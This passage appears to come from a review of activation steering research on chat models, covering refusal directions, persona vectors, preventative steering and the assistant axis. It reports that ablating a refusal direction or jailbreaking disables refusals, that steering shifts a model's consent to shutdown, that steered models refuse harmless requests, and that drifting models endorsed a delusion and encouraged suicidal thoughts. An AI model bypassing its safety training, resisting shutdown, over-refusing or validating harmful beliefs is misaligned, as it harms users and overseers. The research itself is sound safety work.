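Panickssery and colleagues tested CAA on seven behaviors in Llama 2 Chat: sycophancy, refusal, siding with other AI systems over humans, corrigibility (accepting correction and change by humans), hallucination, impatience about rewards, and "survival instinct". The "survival instinct" vector is misleadingly named, because it pushes the model toward accepting shutdown. With a coefficient of 2, the model told users who wanted to unplug it to go ahead, and with −2 it withheld consent.

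The experimenters used 290 to 1,000 contrast pairs to make each of the seven vectors, then scaled the vectors to the same length. They tested each one on 50 new multiple-choice questions and recorded the average probability of the answer that matched the behavior. They also had the 7-billion-parameter model write open-ended answers, which GPT-4 rated from 0 to 10 for how strongly they showed the behavior. Each cell below gives the results for coefficients of −1, 0 and +1, in that order.

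| Behavior | Multiple choice, 7B | Free answers, 7B | Multiple choice, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siding with other AIs | 0.15 / 0.30 / 0.75 | 0.58 / 0.26 / 0.94 | 0.20 / 0.22 / 0.39 |
| Corrigibility | 0.20 / 0.64 / 0.91 | 2.30 / 2.82 / 4.70 | 0.45 / 0.57 / 0.83 |
| Hallucination | 0.39 / 0.81 / 0.90 | 2.60 / 3.28 / 3.84 | 0.42 / 0.54 / 0.78 |
| Impatience | 0.40 / 0.75 / 0.73 | 0.20 / 1.65 / 4.38 | 0.44 / 0.49 / 0.66 |
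| Accepting shutdown | 0.27 / 0.34 / 0.62 | 4.28 / 4.75 / 5.66 | 0.28 / 0.35 / 0.63 |
| Sycophancy | 0.54 / 0.69 / 0.62 | 0.26 / 0.58 / 1.26 | 0.56 / 0.63 / 0.60 |
| Refusal | 0.42 / 0.74 / 0.89 | 4.60 / 4.62 / 4.62 | 0.56 / 0.78 / 0.86 |

In multiple choice, subtracting a behavior's vector reduced that behavior in both models, for every behavior tested. Adding the vector increased most behaviors, but adding the sycophancy vector also made sycophancy slightly less likely. In free answers, sycophancy scores were lowest when the vector was subtracted and highest when it was added, though even the highest score was only 1.26 out of 10. The refusal vector greatly changed the probability of the refusing option in multiple choice but did not change the free answers.

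The multiple-choice and free-answer results probably differ because the two formats test different things. A multiple-choice answer is a single letter, and the vector comes from activations at that letter's position. The letter's probability can rise from 0.74 to 0.89 without changing which answer the model would pick. A free answer spans many tokens, and its rating changes only if the content does. With 50 questions per behavior, small differences may also be noise, such as the apparent rise in siding with other AIs when the experimenters subtracted the vector for that behavior. The free answers are more relevant to what a steered assistant would do, and they support a weaker claim than the multiple-choice results.

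Stronger steering had more visible effects. With a coefficient of 2, the 7-billion-parameter model welcomed a user's proposal to eat only dessert, and with −2 it warned about sugar and fat. The team kept coefficients low in its main tests because higher ones made the model's writing worse.

The table also provides an early comparison of model sizes. The gap between the results for −1 and +1 was smaller in the 13-billion-parameter model for six behaviors and the same for accepting shutdown. As with LLaMA-13B, the larger model may simply have been steered less strongly. *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) extended the refusal test to the 70-billion-parameter version.

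These behaviors apparently existed in some form before chat training. Panickssery and colleagues made vectors from the base version of Llama 2, which Meta had not yet tuned for conversation, and added them to the chat version. The vectors still worked, particularly between layers 10 and 15. The model may therefore have learned the directions for impatience or corrigibility from ordinary text, much like GPT-2's directions for weddings and anger.

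Steering against sycophancy made the 13-billion-parameter model only slightly more truthful. Subtracting the sycophancy vector raised the average probability of a correct TruthfulQA answer from 0.60 to 0.62, and adding it lowered the probability to 0.57. Work on newer models by Ying and colleagues suggests a reason. They collected cases in which a model changed its answer to a science question after a user with an impressive biography stated a different one, then tried to detect these sycophantic answers with classifiers trained on ordinary true and false statements. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the classifiers scored 0.74 in the base version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama and 0.62 in the chat version. Post-training seems to have moved sycophancy further from other kinds of falsehood, so an honesty vector may do little to reduce sycophancy.

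### A direction for refusal

Steering had a clearer effect on refusal once researchers built the vector from requests instead of answer letters. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they compared average activations on harmful and harmless instructions and selected the most effective of the resulting directions. Removing that direction largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list three health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

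The result shows that refusal depends heavily on one direction in every model tested, including those with 70 billion parameters or more. The experimenters chose the best layer and position separately for each model, so the result does not establish that large models are exactly as easy to steer as small ones. They avoided arbitrary coefficients by adding the unscaled difference between each model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests, so the size of the push matched that model's own typical gap between the two.

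Both this experiment and the one on CAA steered Llama 2 Chat 7B toward refusal, but CAA had no effect on free answers. Panickssery and colleagues derived the CAA vector from the letters of multiple-choice answers and added it only after the prompt. Arditi and colleagues derived theirs from the requests and added it at every position, including the prompt. They also tested it on ordinary instructions that the model would normally have followed, whereas the CAA test used questions that already drew middling refusal scores. A failure to steer a model can therefore come from the vector or the test rather than from a limit of the model.

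The yoga answer raises the question of whether steering makes a model refuse directly or makes it represent the request as harmful. Either would produce a refusal, and contrasting harmful with harmless instructions doesn't separate the two. *Minionese* (2026) summarizes experiments by Zhao and colleagues (2025) that did. They found one direction for harmfulness at the tokens of the request and another for refusal at the tokens that follow it. When a jailbreak, a prompt written to get around safety training, stopped a model from refusing, the model could still represent the request as harmful. Steering can therefore change whether a model refuses without changing whether it represents the request as harmful.

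*Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) points out that CAA does not account for how much of a behavior is already present. CAA adds the same vector whether the model was about to refuse a request or answer it, so a given coefficient does not correspond to a given level of refusal.

### Refusing only chosen requests

A vector that makes a model refuse everything has no practical use. Turner's team had met a version of this problem with GPT-2-XL, when they could not make the model scream only after the word "goose". Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, solved it by taking the condition out of the steering vector and putting it in a separate test:

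x′ = x + s × c × v

Here v is a refusal vector, c is its coefficient, and s is a switch that is either 1 or 0. A second vector, the condition vector, is used to set the switch. The experimenters make it from prompts that belong to a category, such as harmful requests, and prompts that do not. When a new prompt arrives, they measure the similarity between its activation and the condition vector at a chosen layer. If the similarity falls on the chosen side of a threshold, s is set to 1 and the refusal vector is applied for the rest of the answer. An automatic search picks the layer, the threshold, and whether the similarity must be above or below it.

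The team tested this on 450 harmful and 500 harmless requests. The table shows the share that three of the models refused, before and after conditional steering.

| Model | Harmful requests | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 Chat | 45.8% → 90.7% | 0.0% → 2.2% |
| OLMo SFT | 53.1% → 86.2% | 5.2% → 6.0% |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3% → 83.3% | 1.0% → 2.4% |

Without steering, Llama 2 Chat 13B, which Meta had trained heavily for safety, refused 88.4% of the harmful requests and 3.0% of the harmless ones. Conditional steering brought models with weaker safety training to about the same level without changing their weights. The low rate of unwanted refusals may make the method look better than it is, because the harmless requests were ordinary tasks from the same collection that supplied the harmless examples for the condition vector. Innocent requests that sound dangerous would be a harder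 test.

Lee and colleagues also combined conditions, so that a model could refuse both hate speech and requests for legal opinions but answer everything else. Reversing the comparison made the model refuse everything outside a category, as the operator of a health assistant might want. The model also refused kinds of request not used to build the vector, such as questions about gambling. Restricting a model this way worked better for categories with more distinct meanings. Hate speech, for example, was easier to isolate than legal opinions, which overlap with many everyday topics.

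The method's success depends on both the model's activations, which help identify the kind of request, and a few lines of ordinary code, which determine what happens next. These experiments therefore don't show that a steering vector can apply a conditional rule by itself. *AlphaSteer* (2025) replaces the explicit switch with a learned transformation that produces a push toward refusal from the activations of harmful requests and almost no push from those of harmless ones.

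### Unwanted refusals

Many chat models refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. One remedy is to steer them away from refusal. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026) found that models steered this way still refused most plainly harmful requests but were consistently more vulnerable to jailbreaks. An evaluation that used only plainly harmful requests would have missed this side effect.

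Steering with a vector for a more specific kind of refusal changes the style of a model's refusals more than it changes which requests the model refuses. Models refuse for many reasons, for instance because a request is unsafe, because they lack the ability to help or because the question is too vague. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal. The directions differed, although those for safety and content rules resembled each other more than they resembled the rest. Steering along any of them produced much the same trade-off between wanted and unwanted refusals. An analysis with sparse autoencoders found that all 11 kinds share a core set of features, which may explain the similar results, while other features specific to each kind affect how the refusal is worded.

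### How many dimensions refusal needs

These results complicate the idea of a single refusal direction, as does work by Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), which *Minionese* also describes. They found multidimensional cones of directions that can each control refusal. This is compatible with the earlier finding, because one direction can be enough to control a behavior even if many others would also work.

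*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, October 2026) defines the steering dimensionality of a behavior as the smallest number of directions that can reliably produce it when added and suppress it when removed. Control should improve with each further direction up to that number, then level off. A response counts as a success only if it shows the intended change and is coherent, so stopping refusals by producing nonsense does not count.

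Researchers compared two kinds of refusal in Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.1 8B. The first is the refusal of harmful requests that comes from safety training. The second, which they call general refusal, includes cases where a model declines even a question about nuclear fusion because its prompt tells it to decline every request. For each kind, they used three mathematical methods to build sets of one, two, three and five directions from 200 contrast pairs.

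For safety refusal, one direction was enough in both models, and adding more helped little or not at all. Different methods found different directions that worked about equally well, which is consistent with refusal directions forming a cone. Even five directions did not reliably control general refusal. Removing them did not stop Llama 3.1 8B from refusing, and in Qwen2.5 3B it changed the behavior but also damaged the text. The directions for safety refusal did little to suppress general refusal, although the two kinds of refusal can use identical wording ("I cannot assist with that").

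Wang and colleagues leave the cause of this difference open. A likely explanation is that a model told to refuse everything is following an instruction, so steering would have to interfere with instruction-following, which the model needs for almost everything else. Safety refusal may be unusually easy to steer because safety training taught models to respond the same way to a broad class of requests. If so, the success of refusal steering in models of up to 72 billion parameters is better evidence about the effects of that training than about how steerable large models are in general. The October experiment covered only two small models, so it cannot show whether general refusal becomes easier or harder to control as models grow.

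## Persona and character traits in open chat models

To steer honesty or refusal, experimenters had to build a dataset, such as true and false answers or harmful and harmless requests. In 2025 Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues automated that work for character traits. Their method, summarized in Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025), needs only a trait's name and a written description to produce a steering vector, called a persona vector.

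### From a description to a vector

1. The experimenter describes the trait. The description of "evil" in *Steering at the Source* (2026), for example, begins "actively seeking to harm, manipulate, and cause suffering to humans".
2. A language model turns the description into pairs of opposing system prompts, the standing instructions a chat model receives before a conversation. For impoliteness, one prompt asks for harsh answers and the other for respectful ones. The language model also writes questions that might bring out the trait without asking for it.
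3. The chat model under study answers the questions under both kinds of prompt.
4. The experimenter averages the residual stream over all the tokens of the answers that show the trait, does the same for the answers that don't, and subtracts the second average from the first.

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) used five pairs of prompts and 40 questions for each trait. The subtraction is the same as in CAA, but the activations come from whole answers the model wrote instead of from a single letter. That should make persona vectors better suited to changing free text, where the CAA vector for refusal had no effect. The method also works on models that reason before they answer. In *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (2026), adding an "arbiter" vector partway through the reasoning of a 14-billion-parameter model made it settle on a solution and stop.

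Chen's team tested persona vectors on two small chat models, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, focusing on evil, sycophancy and hallucination. With the evil vector added, the models brought up unethical acts; with the sycophancy vector, they flattered the user; and with the hallucination vector, they made things up. Steered text can show a trait strongly and still be coherent. In one example from *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), a judge model gave a steered passage about a remorseless psychopath 94.8 out of 100 for evil and 88.7 for coherence, although other steered passages were less fluent.

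In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) measured the effects of subtracting the sycophancy and hallucination vectors in the same two models and Qwen2.5 14B. Without steering, the trait scores ranged from 4% to 34%. Subtraction brought them below 6%, and coherence stayed above 89% in every case but one. The exception was Llama 3.1 8B, where subtracting the hallucination vector at a coefficient of 3 reduced coherence to 40%. Llama may be more fragile, or the same coefficient may have steered it more strongly.

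Lowering a trait score by steering with a vector does not prove that the vector represents the trait. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) steered with vectors for general roles, such as a skeptic or a judge, extracted without any examples of sycophancy. The best of these reduced sycophancy 68% as much as a CAA vector in a Gemma model and 98% as much in a Qwen model, though they pointed in quite different directions from the CAA vector. A model can apparently become less sycophantic by taking on a more critical character.

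### Preventative steering

When Chen's team trained models on wrong answers to math problems, the models also became malicious, sycophantic and prone to hallucination. Researchers call this unintended spread from a narrow fault to generally bad behavior emergent misalignment. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) argues that it happens because moving the whole model along the "evil" direction fits the faulty examples more easily than learning each narrow fault.

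The team first tried to repair the trained models by subtracting the persona vector during inference. This reversed the change in character, but Anthropic reports that it also lowered MMLU scores. The team then tried what they called preventative steering, which adds the unwanted vector during training and removes it afterwards.

Preventative steering works because the vector supplies part of the shift that training would otherwise produce by changing the weights. Suppose the training examples would pull a model three units in the "evil" direction. If the experimenter adds those three units during training, the model already fits that aspect of the examples, so gradient descent changes the weights little in that direction. Once the experimenter removes the vector, the model's character is roughly the same as before training. Anthropic compares the procedure to a vaccine. Since the finished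 model runs without steering, preventative steering is a training method that uses a steering vector.

The clearest figures on its drawbacks come from *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering* (Chen and Arditi, 2025). Chen and Arditi trained Qwen2.5 7B on 1,000 facts about events after its original training had ended, with each fact rewritten as 20 short conversations. New facts and made-up claims look alike to a model because neither matches anything it has learned, so this training also made the model hallucinate more. They then raised the steering coefficient until hallucination returned to its original level.

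| Version of Qwen2.5 7B | Coefficient | Correct answers on new facts |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | none | 6% |
| Trained, no steering | none | 93% |
| Trained, vector subtracted while it answers | 2.0 | 37% |
| Trained with preventative steering | 1.25 | 79% |

Steering after training lowered accuracy on the new facts by 56 percentage points, and preventative steering lowered it by 14. Steering after training also reduced MMLU accuracy substantially, while preventative steering left it intact at every coefficient tested. Some of the 56-point drop may reflect reluctance to answer rather than lost knowledge, because steering against hallucination partly discourages the model from stating anything uncertain. The drop in MMLU accuracy suggests that reluctance about the new facts isn't the whole explanation.

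Chen and Arditi also used preventative steering while training on harmless medical data. MMLU accuracy barely changed, but sycophancy and hallucination fell from their ordinary levels to about zero. Presumably training adjusted the weights to counteract steering toward traits that the data would not have produced. If so, preventative steering can reduce bad traits below their starting levels as well as keep them from rising.

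### What MMLU did not show

Tang and colleagues checked whether preventative steering also affects refusal. They trained three models on data that encourages sycophancy or hallucination, which raised the trait scores to between 89% and 100%. They then repeated the training with the matching vector at coefficients up to 3. The table shows the trait score at a coefficient of 3. Its last column shows the share of harmful requests from the HarmBench test that the models answered, first without preventative steering and then with it.

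| Model | Vector | Trait score | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Sycophancy | 27.9% | 8.2% → 11.9% |
| | Hallucination | 94.6% | 61.0% → 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Sycophancy | 59.8% | 20% → 14% |
| | Hallucination | 77.3% | 72.3% → 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Sycophancy | 76.4% | 48% → 48% |
| | Hallucination | 70.0% | 91.2% → 6.3% |

MMLU accuracy moved by at most 2.1 points as the coefficient rose, so it did not reflect these changes. The hallucination vector affected refusal far more than hallucination. Most of the improvement in refusal had occurred by a coefficient of 1.25, when hallucination scores were still above 96%. Tang and colleagues suggest that the hallucination data had weakened the models' refusals and that the vector largely reversed this.

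The safety tests also gave different results. With the sycophancy vector, Qwen2.5 14B answered the same share of HarmBench requests as before, but its rate of unsafe answers on XSTest rose from 42% to 59%. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the small differences may be noise.

The two Qwen models allow a rough comparison of sizes. Preventative steering left more sycophancy but less hallucination in the larger model, with no consistent trend. The comparison is also uneven because the experimenters chose the 14-billion-parameter model's layer by scaling up from the smaller model's layer instead of testing several.

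*Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested preventative steering on a wider range of models, from 7 to 70 billion parameters. Each of its nine training sets combined a trait the model should learn, such as answering in French, with one it shouldn't, such as sycophancy or hate speech. The researchers compared several ways of teaching a model only the wanted trait. Preventative steering supplies the unwanted trait through a vector during training, while their own method supplies it through a small set of extra weights, which they remove after training. On average, the best-matched version of their method kept about as much of the wanted trait as preventative steering and suppressed more of the unwanted one, though the margins of error were wide.

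Preventative steering did well in two of three cases where a prompt could not bring out the unwanted trait, but it failed to suppress sycophancy in a base model. The nine cases differ in traits and data as well as models, so they can't show whether preventative steering works better or worse as models grow.

### The assistant axis

A persona vector changes one trait at a time. Lu and colleagues looked for a direction that represents a chat model's default character, the helpful Assistant it learns to play in post-training. They studied Gemma 2 27B, Qwen3 32B (with reasoning mode off) and Llama 3.3 70B.

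The experimenters began with 275 characters, including editors, gamers, ghosts and oracles, and five system prompts for each. The model answered 240 questions under each prompt, giving 1,200 answers per character. A judge model picked out the answers that stayed in the role, and the experimenters averaged the activations over the tokens of those answers to get one vector per character. They also averaged the activations from answers to the same questions with no role assigned. The assistant axis is this default average minus the mean of the vectors for fully played characters.

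The experimenters also computed the directions along which the characters vary most, without reference to the Assistant. In all three models, the first of these directions was similar to the assistant axis. Consultants, reviewers and evaluators lay toward one end of it, and bards, ghosts and leviathans toward the other. The default Assistant was almost at one end of this direction but near the middle of the other directions.

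Accounting for 70% of the variation among characters took 4 directions in Gemma, 8 in Qwen and 19 in Llama. The number rose with model size, which may mean that larger models represent characters in more varied ways. However, three models from three developers are too few to separate the effect of size from differences in training.

Lu and colleagues first steered by adding a constant vector, scaled to the typical length of the residual stream. Steering away from the Assistant made the models take on roles more fully. When Qwen was told to be an economist and asked where it came from, it normally named its developer, but when steered it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Stronger steering often produced mystical, theatrical prose, whatever the role.

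Steering toward the Assistant made the models harder to jailbreak with prompts that assign a harmful character. Without steering, these prompts drew harmful answers 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, depending on the model. Steering reduced that share significantly. Refusals rose slightly in some models, but in most cases the model still discussed the topic and gave a harmless answer.

The axis seems to come partly from pretraining. Adding it to base models made them describe themselves as therapists or consultants more often and mention a religious purpose less often.

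### Drift during a conversation

Models can also move along the axis without a jailbreak. Lu and colleagues had other language models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations per kind of subject. The three models stayed near the Assistant end when helping with code, and mostly stayed there when helping with writing. They moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical discussions about AI.

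In one of these conversations, a simulated user came to believe that Qwen was becoming conscious and mentioned that relatives were worried. Qwen hedged at first but later replied, "You're not losing touch with reality." In another, Llama behaved like a romantic partner to a distressed user and then encouraged the user's thoughts of suicide.

The measurements suggest that a model's position on the axis depends more on the user's latest message than on a gradual drift. The content of a user's message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next answer fell on the axis, but only 10% of the variation in how far that answer moved from the previous one. Drift may therefore come largely from users' messages becoming more emotional or philosophical as the conversation goes on. Ordinary requests can reverse it. After a jailbreak had made Qwen adopt the persona of a dealer in inside information,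 a series of practical questions moved it back toward the Assistant, and it began to refuse some harmful requests again.

Distance from the Assistant is also an imperfect warning sign. Its correlation with harmful answers to a later question was moderate, between 0.39 and 0.52. The angel and demon personas were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

*ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 frontier models in long coding sessions and found that some drifted substantially, mainly in their tone and how they described themselves. This casts doubt on the idea that coding keeps a model in character. However, the models were continuing other models' transcripts, so they might drift less in their own sessions. Adding a single anchor to the conversation largely restored their usual manner, which suggests that some drift can be corrected without access to a model's activations.

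### Activation capping

To prevent drift, Lu and colleagues replaced constant addition with a method they called activation capping. Despite the name, it sets a minimum. Let u be the assistant axis scaled to length 1 and τ the lowest position allowed along it:

x′ = x + max(τ − u · x, 0) × u

The method leaves the activation x unchanged if it is already above τ, and otherwise adds just enough of the axis to raise it to τ. If τ is 5, an activation of 7 stays at 7 and an activation of 2 rises to 5. Adding a constant 3 units would also raise the 2 to 5, but it would raise the 7 to 10.

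Conditional refusal steering and capping both act only when needed, but conditional steering uses a fixed strength, while capping adjusts its strength to the shortfall at each token. Unlike capping, the clamping in Golden Gate Claude, Anthropic's public demonstration of a model fixated on the bridge, acted whether or not the model had strayed.

The experimenters set τ at the 25th percentile of the recorded positions, which was close to the average for ordinary Assistant answers. Capping a single layer had little useful effect, so they capped 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80, all in the later half of each network. They did not report capping results for Gemma.

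With the best settings, capping reduced harmful answers to the jailbreaks by nearly 60%, though Anthropic's *assistant axis* summary gives roughly 50%. Performance was preserved on four benchmarks covering instruction following, general knowledge, grade-school math and emotional intelligence, and some settings raised scores slightly. When the team replayed the troubling conversations with capping, Qwen no longer endorsed the user's delusion, and Llama identified the signs of serious distress.

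These results are encouraging but probably somewhat overstated. The team tried many combinations of layers and thresholds and reported the best results, apparently on the same jailbreaks and benchmarks it had used to choose the settings. The jailbreaks worked so often at first that about a quarter or more still work after a 60% reduction.

The threshold also depends on the language. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) computed the axis for Qwen3 32B separately in 31 languages. Similarity to the English axis, where 1 means an identical direction, ranged from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili. In all 30 other languages, the model's ordinary answers fell below the English threshold. Applying that threshold would therefore alter normal behavior in those languages, most of all in languages with little text on the web. They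 did not test how capping would change the answers.

### Whether larger models needed capping

The experiments on models of 7 and 8 billion parameters used constant steering, while those on models of 32 and 70 billion used capping. The evidence suggests that this difference reflects the researchers' choice of method rather than a requirement of larger models. Constant steering also reduced harmful answers in all three of Lu and colleagues' models. Anthropic said it preferred capping because constant steering might harm capabilities, a problem Chen's team had already found in a 7-billion-parameter model.

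Yoo and colleagues provide further evidence that constant addition works at this size. They gave Qwen3 32B a jailbreak that assigns it a harmful character, followed by harmful requests in nine languages. Steering toward the Assistant at every token lowered the share of clearly harmful answers from 51.1% to 22.9%, a reduction of 55%. Capping had a similar effect, though it was tested with different jailbreaks and scoring. The English axis worked almost as well as each language's own, so constant steering seems to transfer between languages better than a threshold does.

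Capping may still do less damage for the same benefit, but these experiments don't establish how much less. Lu and colleagues reported benchmark scores for capping but not for constant addition strong enough to prevent as many harmful answers. They also aimed to restore the model's usual character, which may disturb it less than subtracting a trait such as hallucination. Their models were well short of the frontier and did no long reasoning, although OpenAI has found related persona features in GPT-4o.

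## Which concepts can be steered, and how reliably

Researchers studying honesty, refusal and persona mostly steered a few behaviors they had picked in advance, and they usually reported averages. This left open how many other behaviors can be steered and how often steering fails on individual questions. Tan and colleagues studied both by applying CAA to 40 datasets and measuring the effect on each question.

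### Forty behaviors, question by question

Most of the datasets came from a collection of test questions that a language model had written about AI assistants' views and personality. They cover political and religious beliefs, moral theories, personality traits, interests such as music, and tendencies such as seeking power. A typical item quotes a statement, such as "I can maximize my goals better by being secretive and working unobserved", and asks whether the model would say it. The model answers A or B, which in many datasets stand for "Yes" and "No".

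Tan and colleagues steered Llama 2 7B Chat at layer 13 and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat at layer 21. For each test question, they calculated how steeply the gap between the two answers' logits rose with the steering coefficient. They call an input anti-steerable when this slope is negative, meaning that the vector has the opposite of its intended effect.

The slopes varied widely within every dataset. On one set of questions about corrigibility, most slopes clustered around a high median. On questions about impatience for rewards, they formed two clusters. In several datasets, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half of the questions.

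An average can hide the questions on which a steering vector has the opposite of its intended effect. Suppose a vector raises the logit gap by 2 on 60 of 100 questions and lowers it by 1 on the other 40. The average change is (60 × 2 − 40 × 1) / 100 = 0.8, which looks like a success despite the 40 questions where the vector worked backward.

The share of reversed questions can also be misleading, because it counts any movement in the wrong direction, even when the model's answer stays the same, as it does when the logit gap falls from 5 to 4. A vector with no consistent effect would also reverse about half of the questions by chance, so a share near 50% suggests that the vector does not capture the concept at all.

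Some of the unevenness comes from the test format. Although the experimenters had randomized the answer letters, the models were easier to steer toward some options than others. Steering worked better in one corrigibility dataset when the answer matching the target behavior was B, and in a self-awareness dataset when it was A. Steering toward "Yes" was generally easier than toward "No".

This effect differs from a model's ordinary preference for one letter, which exists before steering and cancels out when experimenters compare steered with unsteered answers. The effect remains even if they balance the data or correct the model's initial probabilities. These cues explained much of the variation between questions in some datasets but left most of it unexplained in others.

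Tan and colleagues also applied vectors to prompts with added instructions for or against the behavior, though they had made the vectors without those instructions. Behaviors that had responded well to steering mostly still did, with rank correlations of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen, but the effects were weaker on average. Vectors tended to transfer better between prompts under which the unsteered model behaved similarly. This is a drawback because people usually want steering to produce behavior a model would not otherwise show.

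### Aligned and scattered differences

Braun looked for the cause of these failures in the activations that go into a steering vector, using Llama 2 7B Chat and 36 multiple-choice datasets from the same collection. Braun computed each vector from 250 contrast pairs and applied it to 500 new questions. Steering had the opposite of the intended effect on about a third of the questions, ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets.

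One predictor of success was how closely the difference vectors from the contrast pairs aligned in direction. The steering vector is the mean of these difference vectors, and the two small sets below, in which every vector has length 5, show how poor alignment affects it.

| Set | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 | Mean | Length of mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | (4, 3) | (4, −3) | (5, 0) | (4.33, 0) | 4.33 |
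| Scattered | (4, 3) | (4, −3) | (−5, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |

In the aligned set, the second coordinates cancel and the first coordinates add up. In the scattered set, pair 3 cancels most of the first coordinate as well. To measure agreement, Braun used cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. The similarity between each difference and the mean difference averages 0.87 in the aligned set and 0.2 in the scattered set.

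A larger coefficient can't fix the scattered vector. Multiplying it by 5 gives (5, 0), which is as long as the original differences but points in exactly the opposite direction to pair 3. If the model represents a new question the way it represents pair 3, stronger steering will push it further in the wrong direction. Collecting more pairs won't help either if they disagree in the same proportions.

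The real datasets showed the same pattern. In the most steerable ones, the individual difference vectors were typically about twice as long as their mean, and in the least steerable ones they were more than four times as long. The individual vectors had similar lengths across datasets, so the mean was relatively shorter in the least steerable ones mainly because the vectors pointed in less consistent directions.

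Scattered differences also make effect sizes harder to compare. They produce a short vector, so a coefficient of 1 gives a weaker push. Some of the gap between easy and hard behaviors may therefore come from vector length, although this would not explain the reversals.

The other predictor was how well the activations for the two kinds of answer separate. Braun projected them onto the line through the two class averages and computed the discriminability index:

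d′ = (distance between the two averages) / (typical standard deviation within a class)

If the averages lie at −1 and +1 and the standard deviation is 0.5, d′ is 4 and the classes barely overlap. If the standard deviation is 2, d′ is 1 and the classes overlap heavily. Datasets with a higher d′ had larger steering effects and fewer reversed questions.

Even in a dataset that was hard to steer, Braun found a different direction along which the two classes did not overlap. This is weak evidence that a better steering direction exists, because Braun tested the direction on the same 1,000 activations used to fit it. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, almost any 1,000 points can be split into two given classes along some direction.

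Changing the training prompts did not make steering more reliable. Braun compared seven prompt formats, some with explicit instructions or five worked examples. The resulting vectors pointed in different directions, with similarities as low as 0.07, but worked about equally well. Depending on the format, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on 29% to 43% of questions. Braun concludes that some behaviors do not correspond to a single direction, so no constant vector can control them reliably, but acknowledges that the evidence is correlational.

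*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* found a similar link in six newer models, using 38 datasets. The best predictor of steerability was a signal-to-noise ratio, the squared length of the steering vector divided by the total variance within the two classes. Its correlation with steerability ranged from 0.69 to 0.82 across the models.

The same work also suggests that steering can fail when a concept has a direction but the vector is a bad estimate of it. In artificial data with a known concept direction, the ratio closely tracked how accurately the contrast pairs had recovered that direction (a rank correlation of 0.91). Poor separation can therefore result from a bad estimate, which cleaner contrast pairs could improve.

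Other researchers have looked for causes in the individual prompt. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), the most common failures, 30% to 90% of the total, were on prompts whose activations already pointed away from the steering direction. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) attributes reversals to directions in which small changes to the activations sharply change the model's loss. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) notes that a fixed coefficient can be too weak for some inputs and too strong for others.

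### Fifty behaviors in full answers

All of these reliability figures come from multiple-choice questions. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) scored full answers from Llama 3.1 8B on 50 behaviors. They built their vectors much like persona vectors, from five prompts that encouraged a behavior and five that did not, each combined with 20 questions. GPT-4.1 rated how strongly each answer showed the behavior, from 0 to 100. For comparison, they also used ordinary prompts to have the same model adopt each behavior.

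| Kind of behavior | Examples | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | Extraversion, neuroticism | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misalignment | Deception, manipulation | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Persona archetypes | Pirates, vegan advocates | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures | Marie Curie, Alan Turing | 51.4 | 89.1 |

A fifth category, style and formatting, gave mixed results. Steering worked for double spacing but often did worse than a prompt at producing capital letters. The study had no separate category for beliefs, which make up a good part of the multiple-choice datasets.

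Bas and Novak conclude that steering can change a model's dispositions but cannot supply the knowledge to play a particular person. But the prompting scores show that Llama had enough knowledge to imitate Marie Curie, so the difficulty was eliciting it with one vector. Bas and Novak steered only at layer 15, and some of the weaker categories might respond better at another layer.

They also tried coefficients from 1 to 20. Trait scores peaked at low to moderate coefficients and then fell. Coherence and relevance to the question fell throughout and approached zero at the highest coefficients. Archetypes and styles reached the highest peaks, while personality traits and misalignment peaked lower and declined sooner. This conflicts with the averages in the table, where personality traits come first, although public figures did poorly in both.

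Steered answers often expressed the trait but strayed from the question. Across all trials, they averaged 44 out of 100 for relevance and 49 for coherence, compared with about 80 and 88 for prompted answers.

More training data made stronger steering possible. With few examples, the trait score for the vegan persona peaked at a low coefficient, but with more examples it kept improving as the coefficient rose. Bas and Novak suggest that about 10 examples are enough to find the direction, while 100 or more reduce the noise in it. In most of Braun's datasets, 150 pairs gave nearly the same vector as 500 (a similarity above 0.95), so adding similar examples probably helps less and less.

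Across the 50 behaviors, Bas and Novak found almost no correlation (−0.045) between steering success and the size of the gap between positive and negative examples. This seems to contradict Braun, but Bas and Novak did not divide the gap by the spread within each class, as d′ does. A wide gap may not help much if the activations within each class vary even more. The two experiments also covered different behaviors and kinds of answer, so they don't show whether d′ would have predicted success on these 50 behaviors.

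### From one letter to a full answer

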